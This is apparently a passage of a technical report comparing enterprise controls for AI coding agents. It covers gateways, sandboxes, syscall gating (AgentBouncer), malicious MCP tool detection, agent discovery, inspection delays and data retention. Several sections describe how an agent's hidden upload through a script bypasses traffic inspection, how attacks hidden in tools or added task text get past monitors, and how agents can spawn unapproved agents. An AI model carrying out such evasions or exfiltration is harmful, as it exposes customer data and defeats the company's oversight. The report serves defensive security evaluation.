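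Such a company could use a client hook to scan files on the laptop before they reach the sealed relay, or it could put the scanner inside the enclave. Xie and colleagues cite Portcullis, an earlier research system that masks sensitive text inside an attested gateway and restores it in the reply, so scanning and attestation can be combined. But someone would have to review the scanner too, and every update to its rules. The attestation would show which scanner ran, but the client would still have to trust that scanner with the text.

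*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes a different design, in which an enclave can enforce some rules without having its program rebuilt. The client and the operator each state which providers and models they permit, and the enclave allows only what both accept. For example, they could permit provider B only after a temporary failure at provider A. A signed record at the end shows which route the request took and what it should cost. The record would expose a gateway that secretly substituted a cheaper model from another provider, but the design doesn't scan prompts for sensitive data.

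Wang and Tian report that their system added less than half a millisecond of delay to 95% of requests in a controlled test. That figure comes from a test of the software path, so it isn't comparable with AEGIS's. Their trial on Amazon's enclave hardware consisted of 30 live requests, each with a single permitted route, so the more complex rules have had little testing there.

Neither design hides the size and timing of messages, which an operator could use to guess some of the content. Both also depend on the enclave hardware and the model provider being trustworthy. For now, sealing best suits a company that needs an outside gateway for routing and billing and is willing to inspect content elsewhere.

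### The vendor as a target

Gateway sellers can fairly reply that a model vendor's servers are also a concentrated target. A vendor holds data from thousands of customers, so attackers have more reason to break into it than into one company's gateway, and a breach there could do far more damage overall.

The vendor receives the company's prompts with or without a gateway, so adding a gateway creates a second place from which an attacker could steal them. As an illustration, if the vendor and the gateway each had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1.99%. A company's gateway could be better or worse protected than the vendor.

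If the gateway removes sensitive data before the vendor receives it, a breach at the vendor would expose less. A gateway that only counts tokens or keeps logs doesn't have this benefit, and if it stores full conversations, they may be easier to steal from the gateway than from the vendor. A break-in at the gateway could also expose credentials for every provider, as PayPal's engineers warned about their own system.

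Vendors' built-in controls can also give attackers new targets. An attacker who broke into the server that answers Anthropic's inference hooks could read the conversations it receives, but would have less power than one who controlled a gateway.

| What the attacker controls | Can read | Can change the agent's commands | Can use the company's provider credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gateway | All text that passes through it | Yes | Usually |
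| Server around an AEGIS enclave | Sizes, timings and token counts | No | Yes |
| Server that answers inference hooks | Conversations and tool calls | No, only allow or deny them | No |
| Model vendor's servers | All text sent to the model | Yes | Not needed |

The AEGIS row includes credentials because the software outside the enclave stores them. An attacker who controlled that software couldn't read the company's code but could still use the credentials to run up its bill. Wang and Tian's design prevents this by keeping the credentials inside the enclave.

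A company that only needs to block requests can limit the damage from a break-in by using inference hooks, since the checking server can't send commands to laptops. Masking requires a component that can change the text. If the company puts that component in a gateway, it should protect the gateway as carefully as the developers' machines, because an attacker who controls the gateway can run commands on those machines.

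## Actions and agents that traffic inspection does not reach

At moment 5 of the example session, the agent runs a command that uploads customer records to an outside website. A gateway that checks replies or the tool-call event in Anthropic's inference hooks could stop the command before it reaches the laptop. But both receive only the text of the command, and if they allow it, the command runs on the laptop.

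Suppose the agent runs `./validate.sh`, the upload script from the section on inference hooks. The script starts a second program, which opens its own connection and sends the file. The next inference request contains only what the script printed, perhaps "format valid". A proxy could read every message between the agent and the model without finding any sign of the upload.

### Which actions each control checks

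*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how many of an agent's actions different controls check. It lists 15 ways an agent can act. Some use a tool server, either on the internet or on the same machine. In others, the agent starts a program, opens a network connection, schedules a job with the operating system, or leaves a process running after the tool call ends.

Each action gets one of three results:

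- "checked" if it passes a point where the control can evaluate it
- "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it
- "bypassed" if it takes effect without meeting either

A checked action isn't necessarily a safe one. A control that allows everything would still get full marks for whatever passes through it.

For the tests, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent, without a model, so that every run is the same. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start programs, open network connections or access credentials directly. A sensor in the operating system's kernel records what happens, and guardscope compares this record with the control's own log.

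Most of the tests used a coding agent called Pi. The gateways in the table stand between the agent and its tool servers, not between the agent and the model.

| Control | Paths checked on paper, out of 15 | Result for the 15 test actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool gateway for servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP |
| The same, with direct outbound connections blocked | 1 | Also prevented both direct network connections |
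| The same, with local tool servers routed through it | 3 | Checked all seven tool calls |
| The agent's own permission checks or policy engine | 5 | Checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions |
| The agent's permission checks plus a tool gateway | 5 | No further actions checked |
| Kernel control | 13 | Checked seven of the eight other actions and missed all seven tool calls |

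The agent's permission checks and the kernel control covered mostly different actions in the test. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't run that combination.

The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, did much worse than its on-paper figure of 13 paths because a kernel control checks only the operations it watches. *ActPlane* (2026) describes checks that run when a program starts, opens or changes a file, or connects to a network. They didn't cover the tool calls in this test, or one type of network message. The kernel can also report a file's path, but not which tool call opened the file or what the file contains. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

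Toyoda and colleagues, relying on documentation rather than testing, put proxies that handle only model traffic in the same group as agents with no control at all. This slightly understates what a gateway can do, since some can remove a dangerous tool call from a reply, but it is accurate for everything that happens once a command is running. The study lists LiteLLM and Bifrost as able to handle traffic to tool servers as well as models.

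The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the other 11 come from analysis. At least one part of that analysis doesn't fit Claude Code. The researchers cite its built-in file tools as an example of operations that an agent's permission checks miss, but Claude Code's permission rules and client hooks do apply to those tools. The 15 paths are probably more useful to buyers as a list of questions for a vendor than as a score for a particular product.

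### Sandboxes and outbound filters

The guardscope results support Anthropic's advice to restrict the addresses that commands can reach. A permission check evaluates the command that starts `./validate.sh`, but not the connection that the script opens later. A network block can stop that connection.

Many coding agents offer this protection through a sandbox, which also restricts any processes that a command starts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found large differences in their sandboxing. Codex has a substantial sandbox that isolates files and network access on Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that someone must turn on. Pi has none by default, and its developers have documented why.

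Even an active sandbox may cover only part of the agent. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) quotes one vendor's documentation, which says its agent's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file tools follow permission rules. By this description, a local tool server that the agent starts itself would also run outside the sandbox. To keep that agent out of a folder, an administrator has to configure both the sandbox and the permission rules.

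A company can restrict the whole agent by running it under a separate user account. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, does this with standard operating-system features. The agent's account has no administrator rights and can't change system folders. A firewall rule rejects any outbound connection from the account that doesn't go through a proxy on the machine, including connections opened by child processes. Before each test, automated probes confirm that forbidden operations fail and permitted ones still work. A company could run similar probes after each update to the agent or the operating system.

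*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a system that uses this kind of filter alongside model inspection. It intercepts the agent's prompts and replies, and separately limits which outside hosts the agent can reach. The outbound filter reads the destination's name without decrypting the connection. It can't distinguish a harmful upload from a harmless one if both go to a permitted site, but it would be enough in the example session if the format-checking website isn't permitted.

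### What tool servers do on the network

Tool servers need separate attention because many developers install them. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments that found 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. A local server runs with the developer's permissions. The agent receives the server's description of each tool and the result of each call, but no record of what else the server's code does.

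In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether network traffic would reveal malicious activity hidden in MCP tools. They collected 109 real MCP servers with 984 tools and added attack code to the tools without changing their descriptions or normal results. In one example, a tool that reports the time in another time zone gave the right answer while sending dozens of queries to a network device.

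ShieldNet decrypts the tools' web traffic with a proxy and records their other network packets. It turns both into a chronological list of events, which a small language model classifies as harmless or a type of attack. The table gives the results for each tool. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1.

| Method | Harmless tools flagged | F-1 |
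| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, given tool inputs and outputs | 1.3% | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.2, given network events | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| ShieldNet | 2.2% | 0.998 |
| ShieldNet without decryption | 89.6% | 0.977 |
| An older network detector that flagged every tool | 100% | 0.974 |

The first row is the most relevant to a gateway because model traffic contains tool inputs and outputs. Using these, GPT-5.2 detected hardly any of the attacks. The fourth row supports decrypting the traffic, because without decryption ShieldNet mistook most harmless tools for malicious ones.

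The F1 scores are inflated for detectors that raise many alarms, because about 95% of the test cases were malicious. A system that flagged everything could score 0.974. At a real company, nearly all tool calls would be harmless, so false alarms matter more. ShieldNet's false alarm rate was 0.8% for individual traffic recordings. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless tool calls a day would get about 80 false alarms daily.

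The test may also have been too easy. The researchers added a small network signal, such as a ping, to each attack to confirm it had run. Their example recording still contains a ping, so the model may have learned partly to recognise the added signal. This could also explain why it did so well on three attack techniques that were absent from its training data.

ShieldNet added about 21% to the running time. In live use, it raises an alert after analysing a batch of events, so some data may already have been sent out by then. It also can't detect purely local damage, such as a deleted file.

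### Deciding on each system call

Sandboxes rely on fixed rules, but an administrator can't predict what every task will need. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead lets a language model make the difficult decisions. It controls system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

1. A program started by the agent's tool call makes a system call. The kernel holds the call and passes it to AgentBouncer.
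2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision from the same task, or a match in a list of 60 permitted patterns, such as running standard system programs.
3. If it finds neither, it sends the system call to a language model along with the developer's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation for it. The model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it.
4. If the model refuses, the operation fails with a permission error and the agent receives a note about the refusal. The rest of the tool call can continue.

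A system call that opens a connection gives only an address and port, which isn't enough for a good decision. AgentBouncer therefore makes programs send outbound traffic through its own proxy, which decrypts web requests and gives the language model the full URL and the content.

To test the system, Joos and Pradel had an agent fix real software bugs while an attacker tried to cause harm. They used 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or overwriting credentials. For each goal, they tried the attack separately in the task description, a tool, a script on the machine and the repository, for a total of 340 attacks.

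| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules for tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| A check of each tool call against a plan (Drift) | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| A safety model that reads each tool call (Llama Guard) | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| A monitor that ends a process after a harmful event (AgentSentinel) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
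| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer with only its fixed list | 0% | 8.2% |

Llama Guard blocked nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. Drift allowed every attack hidden in a tool, a script or the repository, because the tool calls looked normal. A gateway that reads only prompts and tool calls would have the same difficulty. AgentSentinel detected many hidden attacks, but in 24 cases the damage was complete before it ended the process.

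In the last row, a strict fixed policy stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from writing its changes to the repository. A company could choose a looser list for its own projects, at the risk of permitting something harmful.

AgentBouncer raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and model costs by 38%, or $0.0036 per task. Each task involved about 28,000 decisions. The list and the stored decisions handled all but about eight, which went to the language model. Sending every decision to the model would have taken more than 25 hours.

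Most of the attacks that succeeded consisted of steps that aren't obviously harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The language model is also open to manipulation because it reads the task and the agent's explanation. Attacks that added text to the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. The tests used only one agent, mini-swe-agent, though AgentBouncer should work with others because they all act through system calls.

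In the example session, AgentBouncer would probably stop the upload, even from inside `./validate.sh`. In one set of tests, it refused every attempt by attackers to send a configuration file to an unrelated website. An accidental upload might be harder to recognise if the agent gives a sensible reason for it.

The system would not keep the records from the model vendor at moment 3, because it controls the agent's tools and treats the vendor as trusted. Checking the upload also sends its content to the language model that makes the decision. If another company runs that model, the check discloses the records to a third party, so an employer should use a model that it hosts or has approved for such data.

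### Agents that nobody registered

All these controls require the company to know that an agent exists. Canale and Soulis studied how to find agents the company doesn't know about on Windows laptops. They divide agents and related software into nine classes: command-line agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, editor extensions, programs that run models locally, browsers with agents, development frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers.

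An agent can leave six kinds of evidence: the identity of its program, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files, and traces of past use. Claude Code left all six on the test laptop. A short home-made Python agent left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell, so a list of installed software would not show it.

Behaviour alone doesn't identify a home-made agent either. Canale and Soulis describe a script that contacts a model service and runs commands. If the script contacted a package registry instead, its processes and connections would look identical, so they call that version the agent's behavioural twin. They address this by combining what a program does with the identity of the service it contacts.

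#### The detector and its test

The open-source program Agent Detector scans a laptop every hour. It has a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services and related addresses. It reports known tools, as well as unknown programs that are connected to a listed service and have started a shell. It doesn't read prompts or block anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge.

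The researchers tested it with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, which included three behavioural twins. They repeated the test five times.

| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Scripting program with a secure connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a secure connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
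| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score counts an agent as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs. The score is also a best case, because the scans began seconds after each agent started and the researchers had corrected the detector after earlier runs of the same test. They detected an agent that connected only occasionally, at random times, in 15 of 40 scans.

Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector can't identify them without the name associated with the connection. Windows keeps that name for five minutes at most, so an hourly scan will usually miss a home-made agent that keeps such a connection open. The scan can also miss agents that run briefly, run inside virtual machines, or use a model service missing from the catalogue.

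The test therefore shows which kinds of evidence help, but not what share of a company's unapproved agents the detector would find. The researchers propose a trial on employees' machines to measure how common unapproved agents are and how often the detector raises false alarms.

#### What each vantage point can find

Canale and Soulis compare several ways of finding agents. The table adds gateways, vendor consoles and a column for personal accounts to their comparison, based on how those products work.

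| Vantage point | Unapproved product | Home-made agent | Local model | Approved agent on a personal account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | No | Only if it uses the gateway | No | No |
| Vendor's console | No | Only if it uses the company's key | No | No |
| Network proxy with a catalogue of services | Partly | Partly | No | Sometimes |
| Inventory of installed software | Yes | No | Partly | Finds the program, not the account |
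| Microsoft Defender's discovery of local agents | Yes | No | Partly | Finds the program, not the account |
| Continuous recording of processes and connections | Partly | Partly | Partly | Usually finds only the program |
| Agent Detector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Usually finds only the program |

Use of personal accounts is hard to detect because the program and the service are both approved. Agent Detector would report Claude Code the same way whichever account the developer used. GitHub Copilot is an exception, since its personal and business plans use different addresses. For other products, a company can require its own login through managed settings or examine the credentials in decrypted traffic.

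Text sent to a local model stays on the laptop, so the risk to customer records is smaller. But an agent that uses a local model can still delete files or upload data, and no gateway or model vendor will have a record of why it did so.

An approved agent can also create unapproved ones, for example by writing an automation that calls a model. In Canale and Soulis's model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially if σφ > δ, where φ is the share of these tools that are agents, σ is the number of new tools each of these agents creates per month, and δ is the share of all unapproved tools that the company retires per month. If 10% of the tools are agents that each create one new tool a month, and the company retires 5% of the tools a month, the total grows by 5% a month even if employees add none. These numbers are invented, and the researchers know of no measurement of σ, so the model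 is a reason to count such tools rather than a forecast.

### What a gateway or a vendor's console still needs

A central gateway is easier to manage than settings on thousands of laptops, as gateway sellers say. But it can't control a command after allowing it, and it logs only the agents that send traffic through it. A company that buys a gateway still needs an outbound filter or sandbox on each machine, and a way to find agents that don't use the gateway.

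Built-in controls have an advantage here, because Claude Code and Codex both come with a sandbox that an administrator can require without buying a separate product. But each sandbox restricts only its own vendor's agent, and the vendor's console won't list a competitor's agent or a home-made script.

For most companies, the sensible first steps are to remove administrator rights from developers who don't need them, turn on the sandbox in each approved agent, and limit which websites its commands can reach. An inventory of installed software will then find most ordinary unapproved products. Blocking unapproved model services on the laptop itself reduces the need to find every home-made agent, since an agent can't do much without a model, though the company would still need to search separately for local models.

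AgentBouncer and guardscope's kernel control are better suited to machines that run agents unattended, such as Linux build servers, where a 47-second delay matters less and nobody is watching to stop a bad command. AgentBouncer needs Linux, so it isn't a direct option for a company whose developers use Windows or macOS.

None of these measures covers an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud, where the company depends on the vendor's own sandbox and network limits.

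## How much delay inspection adds to a coding session

A check that takes a fifth of a second is hardly noticeable in a chat, but a coding agent may trigger a hundred such checks before it finishes a task. *CacheWise* therefore treats the time to complete a whole session, rather than the delay of one request, as the right measure for coding agents.

### The formula and a worked session

When the checks run one after another, the delay they add to a session is:

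added time = (inference requests × delay of each prompt check) + (replies with tool calls × delay of each tool-call check)

The delay of each check includes the scan and the round trip to the inspecting server. The formula fits Anthropic's inference hooks, which need one verdict for each request and one for each reply that contains tool calls. A client hook runs once for each tool call, so it may run slightly more often. If several subagents work at once, some of their delays overlap and the formula overstates the total.

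Suppose a session has 60 inference requests. The first 59 replies contain tool calls, and the last contains the final answer. The delays below are assumptions. One of them, 4 milliseconds, matches the median in PayPal's benchmark, which left out content inspection.

| Arrangement | Number of delays | Length of each | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway that only routes requests | 60 | 4 ms | 0.24 s |
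| Prompt checks only | 60 | 200 ms | 12 s |
| Prompt checks and tool-call checks | 119 | 200 ms | 23.8 s |

In *TraceLab*, the model took 11.5 seconds per request on average, or 690 seconds for 60 requests. The 119 checks would add 3.4% to that. The median was 4.9 seconds, so a session without very slow replies might need about 294 seconds of model time, and the checks would add 8.1%. Running the tools also takes time, so the checks are a smaller share of the total.

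The same calculation works for a single instruction. The average instruction in *TraceLab* led to 8.8 requests, about 7.8 of them followed by tool calls, and took 4.3 minutes. At 200 milliseconds each, the checks would add 3.3 seconds. Developers' much longer pauses between instructions don't hide this delay, because the checks run while the developer is waiting for the agent.

Codex has delays of its own, averaging 1.11 seconds per tool call beyond the time spent running the tool, or 65 seconds over 59 calls. The median was only 0.13 seconds, and *TraceLab* suggests that waiting for approval explains some of the longest delays. An automatic check could therefore save time overall if it lets a company stop asking developers to approve routine commands.

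### Measured delays of content checks

Whether 200 milliseconds is realistic depends on the kind of check. *Parallax* (2026) tested three kinds on the actions of AI agents, including pattern rules, which took less than 1 millisecond, and a judge model (Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the internet), which took a median of 2,089 milliseconds.

The third kind was a classifier, a small model that only sorts text into categories. It took 1,947 milliseconds, mostly because the software that runs the model had to start up. *Parallax* gives 10 to 50 milliseconds as typical for this type of model on an ordinary processor. A company could lose the whole benefit of a fast detector by reloading it for every check.

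Other measurements support the lower range for classifiers. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a simple classifier to decide whether a prompt is safe from a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a language model that answers with a single token, allow or block. *Protect* (2025) produces a label before its explanation, so a gateway can act without waiting for the explanation. *RealGuard* (2026) compares models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measures the effect of having the checking model argue both that a text is safe and that it is unsafe before deciding.

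The last column applies each delay to the 119 checks in the example.

| Check | Delay | Test conditions | Time for 119 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules, *Parallax* | Under 1 ms | 43 agent actions | Under 0.12 s |
| Single-token model, *Persona Guardrail* | 19–25 ms (median) | 5 to 50 checks a second | 2.3–3.0 s |
| Simple classifier, *Reflex-Guard* | 53 ms (mean) | Tesla T4 graphics processor, one request at a time | 6.3 s |
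| Models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, *RealGuard* | 29–68 ms (mean) | Direct answer without reasoning | 3.5–8.1 s |
| Label before explanation, *Protect* | 65 ms (median) | Text only; images took 107 ms | 7.7 s |
| Model without reasoning, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | 67 ms (mean) | 500 prompts on one H100 graphics processor | 8.0 s |
| Model with reasoning, same study | 664 ms (mean) | Same prompts and processor | 79 s |
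| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, *Parallax* | 2,089 ms (median) | 73 agent actions | 249 s |

An assumed delay of 200 milliseconds is enough for a small model and a network connection, but not for a judge that reasons. With the Haiku judge, the checks would take more than a third as long as the coding model does.

These figures give only a rough ranking. Each system's developers measured its delay themselves, and an H100 is a much faster processor than a T4. Most of the systems are built to detect unsafe prompts rather than customer records, and their test prompts are mostly much shorter than a coding session.

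A company that uses inference hooks can get a first estimate of its own delay from Anthropic's connection test, which displays the round-trip time for one test prompt. That time includes opening a new connection, which a server can avoid in normal use by keeping the connection open between verdicts. But the test prompt is artificial, so the company should also time its server with transcripts from real sessions.

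#### Slow checks

Medians can hide the delays that developers notice. *Reflex-Guard* took a median of 41 milliseconds per request, but 1% of its requests took more than 326 milliseconds. If slow requests occur independently, a session with 119 checks has about a 70% chance of including at least one that slow. A delay of a third of a second is harmless, but the slowest 1% of the Haiku judge's answers took more than 4,781 milliseconds, which is close to the 5-second default timeout for inference hooks.

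A company can reduce the average delay by running fast checks first, as *Parallax* does. Suppose pattern rules settle 95% of cases in 1 millisecond and the judge decides the other 5%. The average falls to about 105 milliseconds, and 119 checks take 12.5 seconds instead of 249.

This works better for tool calls than for prompts. A rule can safely allow a command that the company already knows, such as the one that runs the project's tests. But a file that passes a rule for card numbers may still contain customers' names, so a name detector has to scan it too.

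### Long conversations

Coding agents resend the earlier conversation with each request, so the delay depends on the amount of text inspected as well as the number of checks. The median request in *TraceLab* had about 119,000 tokens that the provider had already processed and 875 that it had not. An inference hook sends nearly all of this text to the server for inspection every time.

For example, the model that *Reflex-Guard* uses to represent text reads at most 512 tokens at once, so a request of about 120,000 tokens would need to be split into about 234 pieces. Checking them one after another, at 38 milliseconds each, would take almost 9 seconds, which is longer than the default timeout. The 875 other tokens would need two pieces and take about 76 milliseconds. Processing pieces in parallel would shorten the longer check, but the company would need more hardware.

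An inspecting server should therefore avoid scanning the same text twice. It can store a fingerprint of every message it has cleared and scan only messages whose fingerprints are new. It shouldn't rely on Claude Code's session identifier to decide what to skip, because that identifier is unverified. It must also discard its stored fingerprints when its rules change, or previously cleared messages containing a newly forbidden project name would still pass in every open session.

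Scanning only new text can miss information that is harmless in each message but sensitive in combination, such as patient numbers in one tool result and the matching names in the next. The server can reduce this risk by scanning the last few messages along with the new text.

Tool-call checks are less affected because they cover only the model's latest message. The median reply in *TraceLab* was only 214 tokens long.

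### Running the model during the check

A gateway could also send the request to the provider immediately, scan it while waiting for the reply, and hold back the reply until the scan finishes. In *TraceLab*, Codex waited an estimated 3.1 seconds for the first token of a typical reply, so a 200-millisecond scan would add no visible delay.

If the gateway forwards a request while still inspecting it, the provider receives the text before the check finishes, so this method can't prevent customer records from leaving the company. It is better suited to checking for planted instructions, because the gateway can discard the reply before the agent acts on it, though the company still pays for that reply.

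### Holding back a streamed reply

A server that checks a streamed reply has to hold some of it back, because the first few words of a sentence or command aren't enough to check it.

If a gateway holds the entire reply, the developer sees nothing until the model has finished. Codex's median reply of 184 tokens took about 3 seconds to generate at the median speed in *TraceLab*. The longest 1% had more than 3,500 tokens, which would take almost a minute. Part of each reply was reasoning that the developer would not have seen, so the added delay would be shorter than these times.

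When a gateway holds a reply for inspection, it delays the text shown to the user much more than it delays the agent's work. The agent can't run a command until the whole command has arrived, so holding a tool call adds little more than the time the check takes. The delay in displaying text doesn't matter if the agent runs unattended.

For replies that a person reads, the gateway can release the text in blocks. At about 61 tokens a second, the model generates a 50-token block in 0.8 seconds. If a check takes 65 milliseconds, the gateway can check one block while the model generates the next, and the text stays about 0.9 seconds late for the developer. A name or account number may begin in one block and end in the next, so the scanner has to keep the end of each block and read it with the one that follows. The gateway also can't recall a block it has released.

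Anthropic's tool-call check avoids most of this delay by not holding back the text. The developer can read whatever the model writes before its first tool call while the call waits for the server's decision. If the server denies the call, that text stays on the screen.

PayPal's gateway normally doesn't hold streamed replies, but Sasidharan and colleagues report that it does when a data policy requires the gateway to handle them.

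### The provider's cache

Model providers cache the results of processing earlier requests. If a new request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and processes only what follows. In *TraceLab*, 95.7% of input tokens came from this cache. If one token near the beginning changes, the provider must reprocess everything after it.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) compares normal caching with requests that each start with a unique code, which makes the cache useless. The tests ran four models on research tasks that relied on web searches, with instructions of 10,000 tokens. With the best caching setup for each model, caching shortened the wait for the first token by 6% to 31% and cut costs by 41% to 80%.

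Caching saved more time on longer requests. At 50,000 tokens, it cut GPT-4o's median wait from 4,290 to 1,699 milliseconds. A gateway that invalidated the cache on 60 such requests would add about 155 seconds, more than six times the delay from the 119 checks. GPT-4o is an old model and the tasks weren't coding, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

The cost could be a bigger problem than the delay. At the Claude Opus prices *TraceLab* recorded in June 2026, reading 119,000 tokens from the cache cost about 6 cents, and processing them without the cache cost about 60 cents. Losing the cache for 60 requests of that size would add about $32, while the average session in *TraceLab* cost $9.70.

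#### Changes that break the cache

Masking with consistent placeholders also preserves the cache. The cache breaks if the gateway picks a new placeholder each time, or adds the current time or a request number to the standing instructions. Lumer and colleagues advise putting such changing details at the end of the instructions. They also warn against changing the list of tools during a session, which a gateway might do to remove tools a developer isn't allowed to use.

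Inference hooks can't cause any of these problems, because they never change the request.

#### Gateways that improve caching

A gateway can also help. PayPal's gateway uses caching markers to request that the provider keep processed text for an hour. For some providers, it can attach a fixed key based on the caller's identity so that a developer's requests keep reaching servers that already have the conversation.

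The one-hour period is useful because *TraceLab* found that requests often missed the cache after developers paused. Requests read 97.5% of their tokens from the cache after a tool result, but 84.4% after a new instruction. Misses began to appear after pauses of more than 5 minutes, and almost every request missed the cache after an hour. A developer who returns from a 20-minute meeting would therefore benefit from the longer period.

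The gain is probably small for agents that already manage their cache well, since PayPal's best rate of 96% is barely above the average in *TraceLab*. Adding markers everywhere can also slow responses. When Lumer and colleagues cached the whole conversation, including tool results, GPT-4o's first token arrived 8.8% later than with no cache.

### Audit records and outages

Audit records and telemetry don't appear in the formula because no request waits for them, which is also why they can't prevent a loss.

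A company can also use inference hooks only to archive conversations, with a server that allows everything, but each request still waits for the server's answer. Anthropic therefore advises sending the verdict before saving the conversation. A trial in shadow mode also adds delay, because Anthropic waits for the verdict on tool calls even though it won't act on it.

The longest delay occurs when a check that fails closed stops responding. If inference hooks are set to block, a tripped circuit breaker can stop a developer's work for ten minutes or more, at least as much time as the checks would add to 25 sessions like the example.

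The loss is larger across a company because everyone stops at once. If 1,000 developers each run one such session a day, the checks add about 6.6 hours of waiting a day in total. If 300 of them are working when the server fails, a ten-minute outage adds 50 hours, more than the checks add in a week. A company that fails closed would therefore gain more from a second inspecting server than from making each check a few milliseconds faster.

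## Who gets to read developers' prompts and code

To check a prompt, a company has to let a person or a program read it. Suppose the developer in the example session types, "Fix the order import. I've been stuck on it since Monday and I need to be at the hospital by three." The agent then reads `import_orders.py`, the source file with the bug. The company owns that file, but the prompt contains information about the developer's performance and health. European law limits what an employer may do with that information.

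The details about Anthropic's products date from June to November 2026.

### Counting the copies

The table counts the copies of the prompt and the file that remain after the session. It excludes the original file in the repository and any text that a server holds only while a request passes through. The retention periods are defaults.

| Design | Copies | Who holds them, and for how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
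| Vendor audit records | 3 | The laptop, 30 days; Anthropic's ordinary storage, 30 days; Anthropic's transcript store, 6 years |
| Inference hooks with an outside security supplier that stores text | 3 | The laptop, 30 days; Anthropic's ordinary storage, 30 days; the supplier, as its contract allows |
| Self-hosted gateway that stores no text | 2 | The laptop, 30 days; the model provider, up to 30 days |
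| Third-party cloud gateway that stores text | 3 | The laptop, 30 days; the gateway seller, as its contract allows; the model provider, up to 30 days |

A company that uses both hooks and session transcripts has four copies. Anthropic's two copies in the first row expire at different times, but it is unclear whether Anthropic physically separates them.

Anthropic's documents conflict on how long it keeps text sent through its API, which is how a gateway would send it. Anthropic gives 30 days as the standard for all commercial customers, but its *API and data retention* states that the API doesn't keep conversations by default, except for certain models. A customer should have the retention period written into its contract.

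Developers can also send copies to Anthropic themselves. The `/feedback` command sends the conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The developer can include other sessions from the same project from the past week. If a developer agrees to share a transcript after rating a session, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. An administrator can turn off both ways of sharing.

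### Who can open each copy

Any program running under the developer's account can read the laptop's copy. An administrator can shorten the 30 days with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting.

To read Anthropic's session transcripts, a reviewer needs a compliance key with permission to read user data, not an ordinary administrator's key. Anthropic masks nothing in the transcripts, so the reviewer would see the line about the hospital and any password the agent had read. The reviewer also can't limit the list of laptop sessions to one person, so an investigation of a single developer also reveals colleagues' email addresses and session times.

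Other companies may also read the transcripts. Anthropic lists dozens of security products that can retrieve data through the Compliance API. eSentire takes in conversations and investigates threats on the customer's behalf, and Forcepoint loads past activity as soon as a customer connects it. Built-in records therefore bring in another party unless the customer reads them itself.

A security supplier that answers inference hooks receives the whole conversation at every check, along with the developer's email address if Anthropic has it. If the agent reads `import_orders.py` before the tenth of 60 requests, the supplier receives the file 51 times. The table counts these as one copy, but a supplier that archived every check would store 51 copies. Anthropic's own hook system keeps only metadata, such as verdicts and times.

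With a self-hosted gateway, the employer's gateway administrators can gain access to text as it passes through, even if the gateway doesn't store it. If the gateway forwards requests to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, handles the customer's data.

A third-party cloud gateway gives the seller the same technical access. The customer's contract should specify how long the seller keeps prompts, which of its staff can open them, and whether deletion includes backups.

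### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after returning the reply, though it keeps a processed form of the prompt in memory until the prompt cache expires. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the standard Enterprise plan doesn't include this agreement. Customers must request it, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation.

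Customers with this arrangement cannot get session transcripts from Anthropic. The Compliance API leaves their sessions out of its list, and a request for one returns the same 404 error as a request for a session that never existed. A company that wants no storage at Anthropic but still needs records therefore has to keep and protect its own archive.

The agreement also has gaps:

- It doesn't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account or uses another organisation's API key. Managed settings can require the company's own login.
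- On the Enterprise plan it covers Claude Code but not ordinary chat. A developer who pastes `import_orders.py` into a chat creates a stored copy.
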